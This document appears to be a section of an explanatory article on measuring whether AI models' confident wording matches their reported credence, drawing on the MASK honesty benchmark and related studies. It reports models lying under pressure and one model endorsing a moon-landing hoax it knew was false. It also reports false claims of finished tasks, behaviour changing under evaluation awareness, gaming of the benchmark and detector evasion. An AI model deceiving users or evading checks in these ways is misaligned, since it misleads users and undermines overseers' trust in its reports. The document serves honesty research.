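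Fiction is exempt, because a character who dates the bridge to 1850 tells the reader nothing about the real one. Role-play is exempt too if the user knows about it. The exemption shouldn't apply if a developer has secretly instructed the assistant to play a historian who is certain of everything, because the user sees only a confident date. Openly declining to answer ("I'd rather not give a view") is also exempt, because it implies no probability that could contradict the report. "I have no opinion" isn't exempt, because the assistant is denying that it has a view instead of withholding one.

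*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) draws similar lines for its honesty test. It excludes obvious fiction and matters of opinion, and counts only explicit falsehoods as lies, not evasive answers. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested leaving evasive answers out of the score, since evasion is neither clearly honest nor clearly dishonest. One of the test's authors preferred to keep them in, so that a model that always evades counts as never lying.

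### Turning the prose into a number

The simplest check is to convert the wording of each claim into a probability and compare it with the reported credence. The developer can do the conversion with a table of phrases or a model trained on readers' ratings. The person or model doing the conversion shouldn't see the credence, because it could influence the result.

Suppose an assistant makes five claims about the bridge, and the developer later learns which are true.

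| The assistant's wording | Implied by the voice | Reported | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It definitely opened in 1907" | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 (false) |
| "It certainly crosses a canal" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1 (true) |
| "It's almost certainly made of iron" | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1 (true) |
| "It probably replaced a ferry" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 1 (true) |
| "I think its engineer also built the station" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 (false) |

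The gaps add up to 0.75, so the mean gap is 0.15. Nearly all of that comes from the opening date and the engineer, but an assistant that overstated every claim by 0.15 would have the same mean. The gaps of 0.05 mean little, since even a converter trained on readers' ratings was typically off by about 7 points. The claim about the engineer is a contradiction whatever the stakes, because the wording implies that it is more likely true than false, while the report implies the opposite.

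The developer should also record the direction of each gap. If an assistant overstates half its claims by 0.30 and understates the other half by 0.30, the average signed gap is zero, although every claim is off by 0.30.

### Asking for the report more than once

A model's reported probabilities can be inconsistent with each other, even before anyone compares them with its prose. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to "the bridge opened in 1907" and, in a separate conversation, 0.55 to "the bridge did not open in 1907". Exactly one of these claims is true, so their probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.15. A gambler who treated them as fair prices would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bridge opened in 1907 and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it didn't, spending $1.15 to collect $1 either way.

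The developer can correct the two numbers by subtracting half of the excess 0.15 from each, which gives 0.525 and 0.475. This lowers the total Brier penalty for the two claims by about 0.011 whether or not the bridge opened in 1907.

The same kind of test works for other related claims. "Opened before 1910" can't be less probable than "opened in 1907", and the probabilities of all possible opening years can't sum to more than 1. The questions belong in separate conversations, because a model with its earlier 0.60 in context can subtract it from 1. Passing is only weak evidence of a good report, because a model that gave 0.5 to every claim and its negation would also pass.

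Next, the developer asks for the same credence several times in fresh contexts. Repeating an identical request shows how much the number varies by chance, and a rewording that keeps the meaning shouldn't change it much more than that. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. They had decided in advance that the formats should have rank correlations of at least 0.60, but found correlations of 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices.

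The numbers were probably the main problem. About 87 percent of them were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything else. The result is therefore a strong reason to be wary of asking small models for a number, but weaker evidence that they hold several conflicting credences. Larger models may do better, since changing the format affected GPT-6.1 Sol much less than a small open model in Jhang's experiment.

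The developer can then send a message that adds pressure but no evidence, such as "I really need it to be 1907", and ask again. The reported credence shouldn't change. If the prose changes while the report stays at 0.60, the comparison has found the kind of disagreement a second register is supposed to reveal.

### MASK as a worked case

MASK compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Each of its 1,500 scenarios is about a checkable statement, such as the claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent.

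1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false. For example, it may have to continue a draft that already contains an error.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the same statement three times. For yes-or-no statements, it also answers two related questions. If its answers conflict, MASK records that it has no belief.
3. Another language model works out what each reply claims, and a program compares the statement with the belief. A mismatch counts as a lie, even if the belief was wrong.

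The automated result matched human labels on 86.4 percent of 150 sampled examples. Ren and colleagues also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o in a follow-up question whether it had been honest. Its answer matched the test result in 83.6 percent of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly told the truth. A follow-up question can therefore reveal many lies, at least for a model of that generation.

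In 2025, the leading models lied in between 27 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 percent (Grok 2) of scenarios. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews tests of seven newer models, most of which followed this trend. Two were much more honest than the trend would suggest and were also among the most accurate.

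Some Claude models have improved a lot on this test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of an Anthropic system card, gives honesty rates of 95.4 percent for Mythos Preview, 90.3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 percent for Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic found in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had a lower rate than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It more readily endorsed conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked, when a system prompt pushed it to. It wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false but that the response was "low-harm".

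A separate credence report would probably have exposed this mismatch, since the model's reasoning already contained the right answer. Low harm isn't one of the exemptions, so the falsehood would count unless the user knew that the assistant was playing a role. The same model did better on other forms of honesty in Anthropic's behavioural audit, where it was less sycophantic than its predecessors and falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often. One MASK score therefore doesn't measure honesty in general.

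The scores are also easy to misread because *MASK* counts every scenario without a lie as honest. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private scenarios, has scores from about 42 to 96. Scale Labs notes that models evaded the question or had no clear belief in roughly 25 to 35 percent of cases. If that share is 30 percent, a model that scores 95 lied in 5 percent of scenarios and told the truth in 65 percent. A model that scores 50 lied in 50 percent and told the truth in 20 percent, so about 71 percent of its definite statements were lies. A model can also raise its score by answering the neutral questions inconsistently, because *MASK* can't record a lie unless it finds a consistent belief.

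MASK isn't designed to detect overstated confidence. Suppose a model's credence that a bridge opened in 1907 is 0.60, and it answers yes to "Did the bridge open in 1907?" 60 percent of the time. Three answers agree with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28 percent, and otherwise MASK records no belief. If the model says yes every time because 1907 is its best guess, MASK records a belief in 1907 and classifies "It definitely opened in 1907" as honest. To detect the overstatement, a developer would have to replace the neutral answers with a credence report and measure the gap between the reported credence and the probability the statement conveys.

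### Whether the model acts on the number

A model's credence should also affect whether it answers when it has the option to pass. With Bottman and Oblomkov's rewards (1 for a right answer, 0 for a pass and −λ for a wrong one), a model with credence p should answer when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

A model with a credence of 0.60 in the answer 1907 should answer when λ is 1 and pass when λ is 2. The developer can try several penalties to find where the model switches from answering to passing, then compare that point with the credence it reported.

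Ghosh and colleagues let models answer or pass, scoring 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass, so a model should have answered whenever its credence was above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8 percent of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. At a credence of 0.90, each pass gives up an expected 0.7 points. The stated confidence was probably a bigger mistake than the decision to pass, since only 28 percent of the answers were right on the questions where the researchers could compare all their signals.

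A model that acts on its reported number can still be wrong about its chances, as Kumaran's commit-or-abstain results showed.

### Scoring both registers against outcomes

The outcomes in the bridge example show which register was more accurate. These are the Brier scores:

Voice: (0.9025 + 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 5 = 0.273

Report: (0.36 + 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 5 ≈ 0.115

A gap of zero doesn't prove that either register is right. Suppose further training teaches the model to copy the confidence of its prose into the report. The mean gap falls from 0.15 to zero, but the report's Brier score worsens from 0.115 to 0.273. If the prose had changed to match the report instead, the gap would also be zero, but both would score 0.115.

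Five claims are far too few to draw a conclusion. If the bridge had opened in 1907, the voice would score 0.093 and the report 0.075, so changing one outcome would remove most of the difference between them.

With many claims, the developer can also split the Brier score into parts:

Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is like ECE but squares the gaps. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy, so it's high when a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, so it's the same for every signal. Ghosh and colleagues applied these measures to 842 questions for which they had three signals.

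| Signal | ECE (ten bins) | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The stated labels had the lowest ECE and the worst Brier score. After recalibration, the labels stayed close to the average accuracy, so they had much the same weakness as a report that gives 0.60 to every answer.

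### Comparing the report with a probe

Outcomes aren't available for every claim, so a developer may also compare the model's reported confidence with a probe's reading, though the probe can be wrong too. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. Across all their tests, the rank correlation between the probes' readings and the models' raw stated confidence was only 0.09. When they recalibrated both signals separately for each model and set of questions, the correlation rose to 0.83.

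The higher figure mostly reflects differences in difficulty. Both signals are high on an easy set of questions and low on a hard set, so they correlate strongly across the sets even if they are unrelated within each. A developer who wants to know whether the report and the probe agree about a particular bridge should compare them on questions of the same kind and similar difficulty.

The probe also needs a baseline. In 9 of the 11 factual tests that passed the study's checks, a simple classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe first became informative. The early probe may therefore have been detecting topics on which the model tends to be inconsistent. If so, its agreement with the report would be little evidence about the particular answer "1907".

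### False alarms

An apparent disagreement may come from how a developer measures it. Ghosh and colleagues first sorted 831 answers by whether recalibrated stated confidence and agreement among samples were each above or below 0.5. They found 90 cases of excess hedging, with low stated confidence and high agreement, and only 9 of the reverse. The 10 to 1 ratio suggests that the models hedged far too much.

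Most of that pattern came from the cutoff. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, stated confidence never rose above 0.5, so no answer there could count as overconfident. A stated confidence of 0.48 with an agreement of 0.52 counted as excess hedging, while 0.10 with 0.45 would have counted as a match. The average difference between the two numbers was −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114. Recalibration probably helped keep this average near zero, since it pulls average confidence toward the share of right answers. The small average undermines the claim that the models generally hedged too much, but it doesn't show that individual answers matched.

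The options that a test offers can matter just as much. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had GLM-5.2 search for a hidden site in a text adventure. The model could end a game by declaring the quest complete or unreachable. The game ended automatically if the model succeeded, so any declaration of "complete" was false. In 40 games with these two options, the model made one of the two strong claims 38 times. When Bronder added the option "incomplete", the model made them only 7 times in 40 games on the same maps and chose "incomplete" 28 times.

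The two sets of games ran at different times, so the new option may not explain the whole change. Still, a developer who had run only the first set could have blamed the model for overconfidence that the form encouraged. A credence report that offered only "sure" and "unsure" could create disagreements between the registers in the same way.

When Bronder also told the model in one sentence how to win, false verdicts fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58, partly because only 10 games ended with any verdict, down from 43. Results also varied by chance, and on three of the four maps in the first set, no single result came up in at least eight of ten identical runs. One conversation in which the prose and the report disagree is therefore weak evidence that they tend to disagree.

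Other false alarms came from the model that converted the player's messages into verdicts and numbers. It recorded "high" confidence as 0.85 in one game and 0.9 in another. When the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", the model recorded a final verdict of "complete" with a confidence of 0.75. Of the 256 games that ended with a verdict, 11 had a doubtful ending like this, and in 7 of those the recorded number belonged to a different claim, such as whether the map was correct. These errors were rare, but a developer could make the same mistake by attaching the 0.90 for the canal to the opening date. Storing each credence with the claim it describes would prevent this.

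Running more checks also produces more false alarms. If six independent checks each wrongly flag 5 percent of good answers, about 26 percent of good answers will get at least one flag. A developer should repeat the check that raised the flag and look at the claim and the wording before concluding that the registers disagree.

Staged checks can miss real disagreements too, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of the test shaped a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Developers can reduce the problem by also comparing the registers in ordinary conversations, where the user has agreed to this use of the logs. *Avoiding AI Deception*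 (2025) reports that training against a detector can produce evasion as well as honesty, so developers should keep some of these checks out of training.
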